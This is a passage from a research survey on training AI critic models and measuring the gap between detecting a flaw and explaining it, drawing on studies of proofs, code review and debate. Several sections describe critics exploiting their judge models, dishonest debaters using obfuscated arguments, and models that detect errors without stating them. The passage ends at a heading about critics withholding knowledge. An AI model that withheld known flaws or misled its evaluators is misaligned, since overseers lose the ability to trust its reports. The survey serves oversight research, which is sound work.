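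Shao and colleagues also trained the generator to review its own proofs. Without that training, a generator asked to write and assess a proof in one response tended to declare it correct even where the separate critic easily found flaws. The new reward weighted the proof's score at 0.76 and the self-assessment, which had to be accurate and well reasoned, at 0.24. A generator that wrote a worthless proof could therefore still earn 0.24 by admitting this for the right reasons, but would earn nothing by claiming the proof was perfect. With a great deal of computation at test time, the resulting model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. These results show that the critic was a useful guide for a generator, but they are less informative about whether a person could rely on the problems it lists.

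### Other ways to reward the reasons

Later work has found the same weakness in models not trained as dedicated critics. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 888 proofs annotated by experts. The models' balanced score (the harmonic mean of their accuracy on valid and invalid proofs) fell by an average of 9.0 points when a correct verdict counted only if its explanation also agreed with the experts.

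Kong and colleagues trained their critic using a meta-verifier that is given an expert's analysis of the proof, while Shao and colleagues' meta-verifier was given only the proof and the critique. Comparing two explanations is much easier than checking one from scratch, and Kong and colleagues' meta-verifier agreed with human experts 96.7% of the time. But this method needs an expert's explanation for every training proof, and the researchers collected about 2,000. Because they had selected difficult proofs, most of the proofs were flawed, which could have taught the critic to reject everything. They therefore repaired some of the flawed proofs, following the experts' suggestions, and added about 1,200 sound ones. The final system runs the critic eight times and accepts a proof only if all eight runs accept it. It clearly beat GPT-5.5 on held-out proofs, but that comparison measured only verdicts,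 so it doesn't show whether the explanations improved as much.

Multiplying the verdict reward by an explanation reward can weaken training on explanations. *OmniVerifier-M1* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in critics of images. Its critic gets credit for an explanation only if it has correctly rejected a flawed image, and the paper proves that the training signal for explanations shrinks as the critic's verdict accuracy falls. Accuracy on flawed items is what matters here, because only they call for an explanation, and it can be well below the 50% that guessing would give. A critic that accepts almost everything is nearly always wrong on flawed items, and the model from which Kong and colleagues started accepted 61% of invalid proofs. Under a strict product of the two rewards, such a critic would learn little about explaining the flaws it overlooks. Zhang and colleagues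 got better results by training verdicts and explanations as separate tasks. Shao and colleagues' reward is less exposed to the problem because a score that is off by 0.5 still gets half credit.

Zhang and colleagues also worried that a critic would learn to exploit weaknesses in the model judging its explanations. As an alternative, they had the critic draw a box around the faulty part of the image, which a simple formula can compare with the correct box. Boxes led to nearly the same verdict accuracy as written explanations (0.661 against 0.662 for one model and 0.671 against 0.670 for another) and were about a thousand times faster to score. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) does something similar for AI agents that carry out long tasks in software engineering and computer use. Its critic judges every step and earns reward for matching each step's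 recorded label. A critic rewarded for location can't succeed by reaching the right verdict while objecting to the wrong step, but it can still object to the right step for the wrong reason. In a two-line function like `n_lists`, the location also gives almost no information about the flaw.

*EnGRICH* (2026) evaluates written reasons by using human critiques as a checklist. A model marks each human point as matched, missing or contradicted in the critic's text, which gives partial credit and separates omissions from errors. But the model is instructed to check only how the critique handles the points on the checklist. If the only point is the shared list in `n_lists`, the check misses an added false claim about n = 0. *Judging the Justification* (2026) works without reference explanations and rates the reasons for soundness, coverage and how well they support the decision. The soundness rating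 should count against the n = 0 claim, but this again depends on a model recognising that the claim is false.

There is some evidence that the extra work has benefits beyond better critiques. *R-Align* (2026) trains judge models that compare two answers, and penalises bad reasons even when the judge picks the better answer. Generators trained with the resulting judges improved consistently. A judge that picks the better answer for bad reasons will presumably fail once a generator produces answers where those reasons no longer match quality.

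### Errors in the training critiques

Every approach that uses written critiques as examples depends on their quality. Cen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, measured the effect of flawed critiques. They took trained experts' critiques of AI-written video descriptions and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to damage them in controlled ways. They then trained a small video model on each version of the critiques and tested, among other things, whether it could tell a corrected description from the faulty original.

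It succeeded 89.8% of the time with the experts' critiques intact. Removing the suggested fix but keeping the description of the error lowered the success rate to 67.2%. Leaving out a needed correction lowered it to 56.6%. Replacing a true point with a false one, or adding a false point to a critique of a correct description, lowered it to 47.1%, slightly worse than guessing. The trained model's own critiques got worse in the same order.

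This doesn't establish that false objections are generally worse than missing ones, because the two kinds of damage have no common unit. The score for critiques also measured word overlap with the experts' text, so it would fall for any model that learned from different wording. The most practical result may be from the test with no deliberate damage, in which Cen and colleagues used the critiques before a second person had checked them and accuracy was 73.1%. The second check raised accuracy by almost 17 percentage points, even though the annotators were the best of over 600 applicants and had a month of training.

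The value of a training critique also depends on what its writer knows. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) finds that models learn more from a stronger model's critiques than from their own. In *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026), smaller AI agents learned from an expert model's critiques of their actions. Withholding the reference solution and other private task information from the expert reduced the agents' success by 7.5% on average. Detailed instructions on what to look for made much less difference. However, a critic trained on critiques written with this private information might learn to imitate objections it could not work out itself, since it won't have the reference solution when it is used. That could encourage confident guessing, though neither study tested for this.

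### Critics weaker than the generator

If generators keep improving, developers may have to rely on critics that are weaker than the models they review. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* that this can work because a critic only has to point a stronger model in a useful direction. In their experiments, a strong model answered, a weak model criticised the answer, and the strong model revised it. With a 3.8-billion-parameter critic and a 14-billion-parameter generator, accuracy on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 61.6% to 72.1%. On difficult science questions, it rose only from 50.5% to 52.0%. With another pair of models, accuracy on 60 competition mathematics problems rose from 71.7% to 75.0%, a gain of two problems.

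It is unclear how much of this benefit comes from the content of the critiques. The researchers also tested deliberately bad critiques, choosing where possible one that had turned a right answer into a wrong one. They then gave the generator 16 attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. On IFEval, the generator solved 77.8% of problems without critiques, 90.8% with ordinary ones and 88.0% with bad ones, so most of the benefit there seems to come from simply getting a second try. Critique quality mattered more on the science questions, where the generator solved 83.8% without critiques, 90.4% with ordinary ones and 83.3% with bad ones.

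Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model on the weak critiques. They kept a critique only if it was relevant and useful as guidance and the revised answer was correct. They used distillation to train the strong model to behave without critiques as it had with them. Its average accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7%. On 121 held-out science questions, its accuracy rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training. The filter requires knowing which revised answers are correct. Tasks that nobody can grade, which are the reason for wanting weak critics, would need a different filter.

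*TraceForge* (2026) describes a project that trained a critic to tell genuine reasoning texts from generated ones, and a generator to fool it. When the critic was smaller than the generator, it picked up superficial shortcuts within a few hundred steps. It still scored well on held-out examples, but the generator learned nothing useful from it. The project then made the critic at least as large as the generator.

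These findings are compatible. *TraceForge* used a discriminator's verdict as the training signal, so any shortcut the discriminator used directly affected the generator's reward. Jin and colleagues' weak critic only made suggestions, so the stronger model could ignore bad ones, and a separate test of correctness determined what went into training. Human evaluators have neither protection when a critique concerns something they can't check.

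### What each signal lets through

The table sets out the main training signals with the failure that each one permits.

| Training signal | What earns the reward | Failure it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating human critiques (Saunders and colleagues) | Predicting the words a person wrote | False objections in the right style; silence about flaws the labelers overlooked |
| Human ratings (McAleese and colleagues) | A high predicted ranking from raters | False objections that raters cannot check, especially alongside a true one |
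| A better revised answer (tested by Xi and colleagues) | A correct answer after revision | False or vague objections that prompt a successful second attempt; objecting too rarely or too often |
| A correct verdict or score (Shao and colleagues, initial version) | Agreement with the expert's score | Invented flaws in answers that really are flawed |
| A correct score multiplied by meta-verification (Shao and colleagues, final version) | Agreement on the score, with reasons the meta-verifier accepts | Invented flaws that convince the meta-verifier |
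| The correct location (Zhang and colleagues) | Marking the faulty part | A wrong explanation of what is wrong there |
| Matching a list of human points (*EnGRICH*) | Covering each listed point correctly | False objections about anything not on the list |

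## Measuring the gap between detecting a flaw and explaining it

Whatever the training method, a critic may leave out flaws that the same model detects when it acts as a discriminator. The discriminator-critique gap is how much better a model is at detecting flawed answers than at stating the flaw so that a person can confirm it. The gap is awkward to measure because a discriminator returns a probability, which a tester can compare with the truth, while a critic returns text that somebody has to read and judge.

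In 2022 Saunders and colleagues got around this by giving the discriminator and the critic the same task, which was to pick the best of several answers. They then compared the quality of the answers each picked.

### Three scores on one scale

The method gives each model three scores:

- G is the average quality of a single answer from the generator.
- D is the average quality of the answer that the discriminator rates highest out of N answers to the same question.
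- C is the average quality of the answer picked with the critic's help. The critic writes a critique of each of the N answers, and a person judges how severe each stated flaw is. The answer with the least severe flaw wins. An invalid critique counts as the least severe of all.

If D is higher than G, the model can tell its better answers from its worse ones. If C is higher than G, its critiques are useful for checking its answers. The discriminator-critique gap is D minus C.

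A discriminator tested on one answer at a time could score well just by recognising hard questions, because answers to hard questions are wrong more often. Having it pick between answers to the same question avoids this problem, since knowing that the question is hard doesn't help it choose.

Saunders and colleagues mainly used N = 2. Suppose the generator is right 60% of the time. Both answers are right in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of pairs and both are wrong in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. The other 48% are mixed, and only in these does the choice matter. If the discriminator picks the right answer in 90% of mixed pairs and the critic's help leads to the right answer in 70% of them, then

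D = 0.36 + 0.90 × 0.48 = 79.2%

C = 0.36 + 0.70 × 0.48 = 69.6%

The gap is 9.6 percentage points. Picking at random would give 60%, and a perfect choice would give 84%.

Saunders and colleagues also report win rates, meaning how often the chosen answer beats an ordinary answer from the same generator, with ties counting as half a win. When answers are simply right or wrong, the win rate is

(1 + accuracy of the chosen answers − G) ÷ 2

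This gives 59.6% for the discriminator and 54.8% for the critic, so the same gap shrinks to 4.8 points. Comparing published gaps therefore requires checking which unit each one uses.

The size of the gap also depends on the generator. If the generator is right 95% of the time, only 9.5% of pairs are mixed, and the same discriminator and critic differ by 1.9 points of accuracy. The gap can therefore shrink as the generator improves, even if the critic remains as far behind the discriminator on mixed pairs. Dividing the gap by the share of mixed pairs corrects for this and gives 20 points in both examples.

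### What the 2022 experiments found

D and C were both higher than G except on tasks that the models could not do at all. D was higher than C for summaries and for 3-SAT, the task of making every clause in a logical formula true, but lower for adding six-digit numbers and for RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions. On those last two tasks, the critic led to better choices than the discriminator did.

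For summaries, the gap showed no trend with model size across five models. Larger models wrote helpful critiques more often, but they apparently improved no faster as critics than as discriminators. The gap may have shrunk with size on most of the synthetic tasks, but it grew on RACE.

Inconsistent human judgments could account for part of the gap on summaries. C depends on a person deciding whether each critique is valid, and labelers agreed only about 75% of the time when comparing critiques. In one randomly chosen example, a labeler accepted the objection that an answer about a story "could mention the Transitioners" but rejected three others that said it "should" mention them. Such inconsistency makes the critic's picks worse, while the discriminator picks without human judgment at that stage. It can't explain the gap on 3-SAT, where a program checked the critiques.

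### Why a critic can beat a discriminator

Negative gaps look odd at first, because a model that can state the flaw in one of two answers should be able to tell which answer is flawed.

This happens because a person, or a program standing in for one, checks the critic's guesses but not the discriminator's. Suppose the two answers are the correct and flawed versions of `n_lists`. The critic has to object to every answer, and it writes "all the inner lists are the same list" about both. A person tests this, finds it true of `[[]] * n` and false of the other version, and picks the correct function. The critic made the same objection to both, so it may not have known which was flawed.

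Addition works the same way. The sum of 505,579 and 900,050 is 1,405,629. If the answer under review is 1,505,629, a valid critique is that the sixth digit from the right should be 4, which a program can confirm. A critic that gives the correct digit whenever one is wrong will score very well, even if it is poor at predicting whether an answer contains a mistake.

Saunders and colleagues consider this an advantage of keeping a person involved, and for an evaluator it is. But it also means that C partly measures the person's work rather than the critic's. To remove the person's contribution, they defined another version of C in which the model predicts whether each critique is valid and helpful. They suspected that this version would fall below D on the tasks with negative gaps, but they did not check. They also note that writing a critique could help a model reason its way to a better judgment,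 which would be another possible cause of a negative gap.

One critique per answer is also a rather small sample of what a critic can say. Saunders and colleagues therefore tried three variants with eight critiques of each answer:

- A person read all eight and judged the answer by the most severe valid one. This led to the best choices of the three.
- The model selected the critique it rated most helpful, and a person judged only that one. This worked less well, but still better than a single unselected critique.
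- The model selected a critique and its own helpfulness score decided the matter, with no person involved. The results were noisy, and using eight critiques instead of one brought no clear benefit.

Even the version in which a person read eight critiques seemed to do worse than the discriminator, so the chance of drawing a single poor critique does not fully explain the gap on summaries.

Picking from four answers with the critic's help worked better than picking from two, but picking from eight may have worked worse than picking from four. This is probably because the method favors answers with no serious valid critique. With more answers, there is a greater chance that one has a bad flaw the critic misses, and that answer will then look best.

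### Honest and misleading pairs

A further problem with the comparison on summaries is that people judged the quality of the chosen answers, and people miss flaws. For another test, Saunders and colleagues paired their deliberately misleading summaries with honest ones, so they knew which answer was better even if no reader could find the flaw.

They describe the test as a simple form of debate with two steps, in which one model answers and another objects. An answer counts as good if the objection fails. In this version the model judged the objections too:

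1. The largest model writes N critiques of each summary.
2. It scores each critique for how likely a person is to find it valid and helpful, and keeps the highest score for each summary.
3. The summary whose best critique has the lower score counts as the honest one.

The researchers compared these choices with the discriminator's, which came from rating the two summaries directly. The choices based on critique scores got better as N increased, but never matched the discriminator's and seemed to be levelling off below that standard. At least for this task, training on such scores looked less promising than training on people's direct judgments of the answers.

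This removes the advantage that produced the negative gaps, since nobody checks the critic's guesses. But a wrong choice no longer shows that the critic failed to state the flaw, because it may have stated the flaw and then given a higher score to a trivial objection to the honest summary. Saunders and colleagues suspected that their scores favored nitpicks because the scores were predictions of whether a critique was helpful and didn't account for how severe the problem was. In one of their published samples, all five critiques of an answer are about "principals" as a misspelling of "principles", and two of them scored above 0.7 out of 1. Scoring severity might have worked better. The researchers also note that labelers' mistakes on these summaries may have been mostly careless, and careless mistakes average out over enough training data. Judging answers by their critiques should help more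 where people are misled in a consistent direction.

### Leike's measurement on planted flaws

Leike described a more direct measurement to Filan, in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023):

1. Take an answer and make a copy with a subtle flaw in it.
2. Train the model to tell originals from flawed copies, and record its accuracy on new ones.
3. Ask the model to critique the flawed copies, and record how often it names the planted flaw.
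4. Compare the two percentages.

Graders only have to check whether the critique mentions the recorded flaw, not rate the quality of the answer or the severity of the flaw. The original answer doesn't have to be perfect, so researchers can use the method on tasks where no expert could describe a perfect answer.

However, subtracting one percentage from the other gives a misleading gap, because a discriminator choosing between two options will be right half the time by luck, even if it detects nothing. A critic that makes only a few objections will hardly ever name a specific bug in a long program by luck.

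A simple guessing model corrects for this. Suppose the discriminator detects the flaw in a share k of cases and guesses in the rest. Its accuracy a is then

a = k + (1 − k) ÷ 2

which means that k = 2a − 1. An accuracy of 90% corresponds to detecting the flaw in 80% of cases and guessing correctly in half of the remaining 20%. If the critic names the flaw in 60% of cases, the gap is 20 points, while simple subtraction gives 30. The table shows how much this matters at different levels of accuracy.

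| Discriminator accuracy | Flaws detected, after correcting for guessing | Flaws the critic names | Simple subtraction | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 60% | 35 points | 30 points |
| 90% | 80% | 60% | 30 points | 20 points |
| 80% | 60% | 60% | 20 points | 0 |
| 75% | 50% | 60% | 15 points | −10 points |

In the last two rows, simple subtraction finds a sizeable gap where there is none.

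The same reasoning changes how to interpret the 2022 scores. In the example with mixed pairs, people helped by the critic chose the right answer 70% of the time. This could happen if the critic named the real flaw in 40% of mixed pairs, and the person rejected every false objection and picked at random in the other 60%. The discriminator's 90% corresponds to detecting the flaw in 80% of mixed pairs. Under these assumptions, the critic would fail to explain half of what the discriminator detects, even though the gap in accuracy is only 9.6 points.

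A real model's judgments don't divide neatly into detections and guesses. A discriminator may have only weak evidence in every case, and then there is no definite set of flaws that it detects. The corrected figure is still a better summary than simple subtraction, but it is an estimate that depends on assumptions about guessing.

Averages also don't show whether the discriminator and the critic succeeded on the same flaws. If the discriminator detects 80% of flaws and the critic names 60%, then between 20% and 40% of flaws were detected but not explained, depending on how many of the discriminator's misses the critic named. To get the exact figure, a tester has to record both results for each flaw and count the cases in which the discriminator succeeded and the critic failed. Even the range can't be calculated from scores of different kinds. For instance, Recchia and colleagues' detection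 scores for *FindTheFlaws* cover both flawed and sound items, while their naming scores cover only flawed ones.

### What CriticGPT's discriminators can tell us

The measurement also assumes that training a discriminator brings out whatever the model can detect. In 2023 Leike thought there was good reason to believe this, because training can adjust every part of the network at once. In a deliberately unrealistic example, he supposed that a single neuron indicated whether code was bad. The number of examples needed to find it would be about the logarithm of the number of neurons, or around 30 examples for a billion neurons.

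A year later, McAleese and colleagues, including Leike, tested the assumption using discriminators they had trained to recognise tampered code. They gave the discriminators a lot of extra good and bad code and tuned the mixture for the best performance. In the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time.

If the discriminator captured everything the model could detect, critics should have caught almost none of these bugs. If these cases made up a tenth of the tampered programs, then at least 5% of the inserted bugs were ones that a critic named and the discriminator missed. McAleese and colleagues also found that discriminator scores did not predict critics' performance especially well. They tentatively concluded that training a discriminator was not enough to extract the model's knowledge, and left the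 gap to future work.

Their data therefore aren't enough to estimate the gap. They plot the largest discriminator's overall accuracy and report separately how often critics named inserted bugs, but they don't say how often the discriminator detected a bug that the critic left out. Subtracting one average from the other would be especially unreliable because the discriminator and the critics clearly succeeded on different bugs. The discriminators also had training data that the critics lacked, and their task was to recognise tampering, so an unmodified program counted as untampered even if it already had a bug.

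### Scoring the verdict and the reason together

Most studies from 2025 and 2026 ask a model for a verdict and a reason in a single response instead of training a separate discriminator. They then count how many of the correct verdicts come with a correct reason. *R-Align*, for example, reports the share of cases in which a judge model reaches the right verdict but its reasoning doesn't match a reference explanation.

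*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) gives an example in which two models preferred the same piece of creative writing. One offered generic praise such as "better plot" and matched 8.3% of a human checklist of reasons. The other matched all of it, including a point about confusion between characters.

This kind of test takes fewer resources than the earlier ones but measures something slightly different. Some verdicts are right by luck, which makes the gap look too large. The test can also make the gap look too small, because it leaves out flaws that a trained discriminator might detect but the model misses when it gives an ordinary verdict.

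#### Short programs

On short programs, current models explain nearly every bug they detect. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) had six models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, review 612 buggy Python and Java programs. When asked for a verdict, an explanation and a fix, the models rejected the buggy program about 99% of the time. The explanation identified the planted bug in 99.5% of those 3,643 rejections and named a different defect in only four.

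One of the programs was meant to compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Claude Haiku explained the bug well, tracing how the call for 35 and 21 led to a call for 14 and 21 that then repeated forever. Its fix put the remainder in the right position, and the function passed its tests.

Other models judged the explanations, and Farrag did not compare their judgments with those of people. In a demanding check, the judges correctly classified all 30 genuine explanations and all 30 that had been rewritten to blame the wrong line of the same program. The proposed fixes give some evidence that doesn't depend on a judge. They passed the available tests in 93.1% of cases, and in 85.1% on the two most thorough sets of tests. However, a fix can work even if the diagnosis is wrong, or fail even if it is right.

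The measured gap depends heavily on how strictly a tester defines an explanation. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), the study that Farrag replicated, compared the models' explanations with the benchmark's bug categories and found that they matched in 38% to 75% of cases. The models usually described correctly what went wrong, but often put the cause in a different category, such as "missing logic" where the benchmark had "value misuse". Farrag's judges checked only whether the explanation pointed to the line or expression that had changed. The two studies also used different models, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the easier criterion. For an evaluator, pointing to the right line and describing the failure is probably enough in most cases, whatever the category.

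Asking for an explanation can also change the verdict. Farrag's models wrongly rejected 10.6% of programs labelled correct when asked only for a verdict, 14.0% when also asked to explain, and 16.0% when asked for a fix as well. Some of those programs turned out to have real defects, and after correcting for that, the rise was from 3.7% to 5.9%. The models missed about 1% of the buggy programs in either case. To measure what a model detects when it isn't asked for reasons, a tester should therefore request the verdict separately.

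#### Advanced proofs

On university-level proofs, models still detect flaws more often than they explain them correctly. The 11 models that Kong and colleagues tested correctly rejected an average of 57.5% of invalid proofs. When their explanations also had to agree with the experts, the average fell 12.3 points to 45.2%, so roughly one in five correct rejections came with a wrong or incomplete explanation.

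Some of these rejections were probably lucky. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting also rejected 21.1% of the valid proofs, nearly always because it was too strict about things like notation or steps that mathematicians conventionally omit. It presumably rejected some invalid proofs for similar reasons, without noticing the error that makes them invalid. If it rejected 21.1% of the invalid proofs whose real error it missed, then it found the real error in about 66% of all invalid proofs, although it rejected 73.3%. It explained the error in 55.1%, so the gap between detecting and explaining is about 11 points, rather than the 18 points you get by subtracting from the raw rejection rate.

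The last column of the table makes the same correction for several of the models.

| Model | Rejects invalid proofs | Rejects them with a correct explanation | Rejects valid proofs | Simple gap | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest setting) | 73.3% | 55.1% | 21.1% | 18.2 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 55.8% | 21.9% | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 50.8% | 33.1% | 14.2 | −3.1 |
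| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.0% | 39.1% | 6.0% | 9.9 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 35.0% | 3.6% | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| Average of all 11 | 57.5% | 45.2% | 14.7% | 12.3 | 5.8 |

The correction is rough, and GPT-5.2's negative result suggests it sometimes removes too much. Still, the average gap is probably between 6 and 12 points.

A critic can have a small gap and still miss most flaws. Claude Opus 4.8 explained nearly everything it rejected, but it accepted 62% of the invalid proofs. GPT-5.5 had a larger gap but correctly explained far more errors. Someone choosing a critic should look first at the share of all flaws it correctly explains. The gap is more useful for deciding how to improve a critic, because it roughly shows how much better the critic could get without detecting more flaws.

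Kong and colleagues also compared the models' critiques with their ability to write proofs, much as the 2022 study compared C with G. On 31 problems used for both tasks, models that wrote better proofs also tended to be better at rejecting invalid ones for the right reasons, with a rank correlation of 0.78. But GPT-5.5, which wrote the best proofs, overlooked many errors of kinds it rarely made itself.

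How a tester presents the proof also matters. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, had a model rewrite each proof as self-contained steps, each with its own premises and conclusion, and then checked the steps separately. In one competition proof, an early result showed only that a set could not contain both a number and its negative. A later step used this result as if it showed that all nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. Checking that step by itself made the error easy to see.

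They tested the method on 16 AI-written proofs of research-level problems, in which referees had found 24 errors. A critique counted only if it gave the right reason. GPT-5.5 correctly explained 54% of the errors when it read the whole proof and 66% when it checked the rewritten steps, with about the same precision. The test is very small. It also didn't score detection separately, so it can't be used to calculate a gap, and the rewriting may well have improved detection too. But it does show that a critic's score depends on both the model and the procedure for questioning it, and so will any gap calculated from that score.

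Barkallah and colleagues also used 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected an error. A smaller model missed about 40% of these known errors even after eight attempts. The test only required the model to locate the error, so it probably overestimates how often the model understood it.

#### Security bugs

Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, report what looks like the largest gap. They gave four models 64 pairs of functions. One function in each pair had a use-after-free bug, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released, and the other was the repaired version. GPT-5.5 gave the right verdict 60% of the time but correctly named the type of vulnerability in only 16% of cases, an apparent gap of 44 points.

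Nearly all of that gap disappears after correcting for guessing. An accuracy of 60% on matched pairs corresponds to detecting the bug in only about 20% of cases, which leaves a gap of around 4 points. GPT-5.5 also called both versions vulnerable in 44% of pairs, which fits the idea that it usually couldn't tell a bug from its repair. The other three models did no better, getting 46% to 59% of verdicts and 3% to 13% of bug types right. Their main problem was detection, so teaching them to write better explanations would not have helped much.

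Even naming the right type of flaw is a fairly weak test. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, an outdated comment suggests that a function releases some memory, though its code does not. A model relied on the comment and reported a use-after-free bug at that point. The program does contain such a bug, but several lines further down. The verdict and the type are both correct, but a developer who acted on the explanation would repair the wrong line.

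### Whether the gap has narrowed

None of these studies repeats the 2022 comparison on summaries, so they don't directly show how the gap has changed since then. The gap has almost disappeared for planted bugs in short programs, where both detection and explanation are close to perfect, but it remains for advanced proofs. Both results are from 2026, which suggests that the difficulty of the material matters at least as much as the age of the model. The models tested on proofs have since had successors, so those results may already be somewhat out of date.

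There is evidence that training can narrow the gap. In DeepSeekMath-V2, rewarding the critic for sound reasons improved its analyses, at least as rated by the model that provided the rewards, but did not make its scores more accurate.

Models sometimes detect a problem without mentioning it. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) found cases in which reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, noticed a contradiction in a question but ignored it in their final answer. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that such models can recover from errors that researchers insert into their working, and reach the right answer, without ever stating that there was an error. A test that checks only whether the final answer mentions the flaw would count both as failures to detect it. Neither finding shows how often a model would do this when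 asked directly for a critique, but they do show that a model's silence is weak evidence that it found nothing wrong.

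## What the gap means and why a model may detect what it does not explain

At least five things could explain why a discriminator flags `n_lists` while a critic built on the same model criticizes only the function's name. The model may have detected the shared list and left it out of the critique, but in some of the other cases it has no information about the shared list to include.

### Cues that are not flaws

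A discriminator is rewarded for separating flawed answers from sound ones, however it does so. Saunders and colleagues suspected that theirs might recognise labelers by their writing style and associate some of them with worse summaries. It could then reject a summary without finding anything wrong with it. Planted flaws add another shortcut. At Leike's 2023 talk, an audience member objected that a discriminator might detect that someone had edited the text, whether or not the edit made it worse. Leike agreed that removing such cues could be quite difficult.

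One way to estimate their influence is to hide the information that a real judgment would need. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave small models a list of premises and asked whether a conclusion followed. They also trained probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations as input. A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random valid conclusion above a random invalid one, so guessing gives 0.5. With the premises included, a probe on a 0.6-billion-parameter model scored 0.96. With the premises removed, a probe still scored 0.82, although nothing in the input showed whether the conclusion followed.

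The result depended heavily on how the researchers made the false conclusions. When they negated a true one, the probe scored 0.93 without the premises, probably because many negated sentences sound implausible on their own. When they kept the words but swapped the roles, it scored 0.59 without the premises and 0.92 with them. The equivalent test for a summary is to hide the passage from the discriminator. If it still does well, it is mostly reacting to something other than errors about the passage.

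### Evidence with no short explanation

Some real evidence is hard to put into words. Saunders and colleagues give the example of telling cats from dogs, which people do easily without being able to explain why a particular photo shows a cat and not a dog. A discriminator that has seen many programs may correctly give a function an 80% chance of having a bug because it resembles others that failed. The only honest critique it could offer would be "code like this often breaks", which an evaluator can't confirm.

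Even exact reasoning may be impossible to explain at a usable length. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a computation can be short in the form an AI uses but far too long to write out in steps a person could judge. This can't be the problem with `n_lists`, because the explanation takes one sentence. It is a more plausible problem for a research plan that strikes an experienced reader as unlikely to work.

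### Knowing that an argument fails without knowing where

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described a problem from experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument for a false conclusion, and although both debaters knew the argument contained an error, neither could find it. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

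Their illustration uses a very large number, but a small one shows how it works. Suppose someone argues that 91 is prime:

1. No prime below 5 divides 91.
2. No prime from 5 up to the square root of 91, about 9.5, divides 91.
3. Therefore 91 is prime.

For every odd prime p, dividing 2^(p−1) by p leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2^90 by 91 leaves 64. So 91 is not prime, and step 1 or step 2 must be false, but the calculation doesn't show which.

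It takes only a moment to find that 7 divides 91, which makes step 2 false. Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. Anyone who could reliably name the false step for that number could narrow down a factor by repeatedly moving the dividing point and naming the false step again.

A discriminator could reject the argument with near certainty, while an honest critic could say only that there is a mistake somewhere. But a dishonest critic can say the same about a sound proof. An evaluator who accepts this objection will therefore reject sound proofs, while requiring the critic to locate the mistake means accepting some false ones. Checking steps at random doesn't help much if the argument is long. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, checking 50 at random finds it 5% of the time.

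Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example would cause real trouble, because a judge could learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primality. They had no such way to expose the physics arguments, which rested on many reasonable-sounding subclaims. If the overall answer was wrong, each subclaim had roughly an even chance of being true.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) notes that in older debate protocols, where a debater loses by failing to identify a flaw, a dishonest debater can use an obfuscated argument to force a draw. In the protocol from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), one AI, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims, and another, the estimator, assigns each a probability instead of having to name the false one. The paper proves that an honest estimator can win on average with about as much computation as its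 dishonest opponent. An honest prover can win too, but only if it finds a stable way to split the problem, roughly one in which small errors in the probabilities don't overturn the conclusion. Some problems may have no such split that an AI could find efficiently. Even when the protocol works, the evaluator gets a better-supported verdict but may still not learn what is wrong.

### A critic that has not learned to say it

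The critic may just have had too little practice at reporting this kind of flaw. Saunders and colleagues trained their critic by imitation, and they thought it unlikely to write a critique that a human labeler wouldn't have written. Their discriminator, however, could pick up patterns that no labeler had described.

The smallest model that Villuri and colleagues tested answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions, though half the correct answers were "no". But its output probabilities separated valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.89, because its preference for "yes" was weaker when the conclusion was invalid. Moving the cut-off raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and so did showing the model four worked examples. The probe did provide extra information, but only a little, and even less in larger models. The result doesn't transfer directly to written critiques, since the study used yes-or-no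 verdicts from models of at most 8 billion parameters. It does suggest trying better prompts and thresholds before concluding that a model is hiding what it knows.

A model may lose more information when it puts a judgment into words. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), an internal error signal correlated at 0.91 with the model's preference for "yes" or "no" when the model was asked to check its answer, but at only 0.60 with its stated confidence.

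*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* reports how often models recover from arithmetic errors inserted into their reasoning. On grade-school problems, three DeepSeek-R1 models reached the right answer without correcting the error in writing in 55% to 78% of cases, and corrected it openly in under 6%. Qwen3-4B corrected it openly in 42.7% of cases and recovered silently in 20.1%. Such a large difference makes it plausible that training affects whether a model states the errors it detects. However, when the models had made the errors themselves, they recovered silently in at most 1.9% of all cases, so tests with inserted errors may exaggerate how often models detect errors without stating them.

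A probe's success does not necessarily show that a model knows about a flaw, because the model may not use the information the probe extracts. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) put wrong intermediate results into arithmetic problems. Their probes distinguished corrupted from clean problems almost perfectly, but were close to chance at predicting whether the corruption would lead to a wrong final answer.

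### A critic that withholds it

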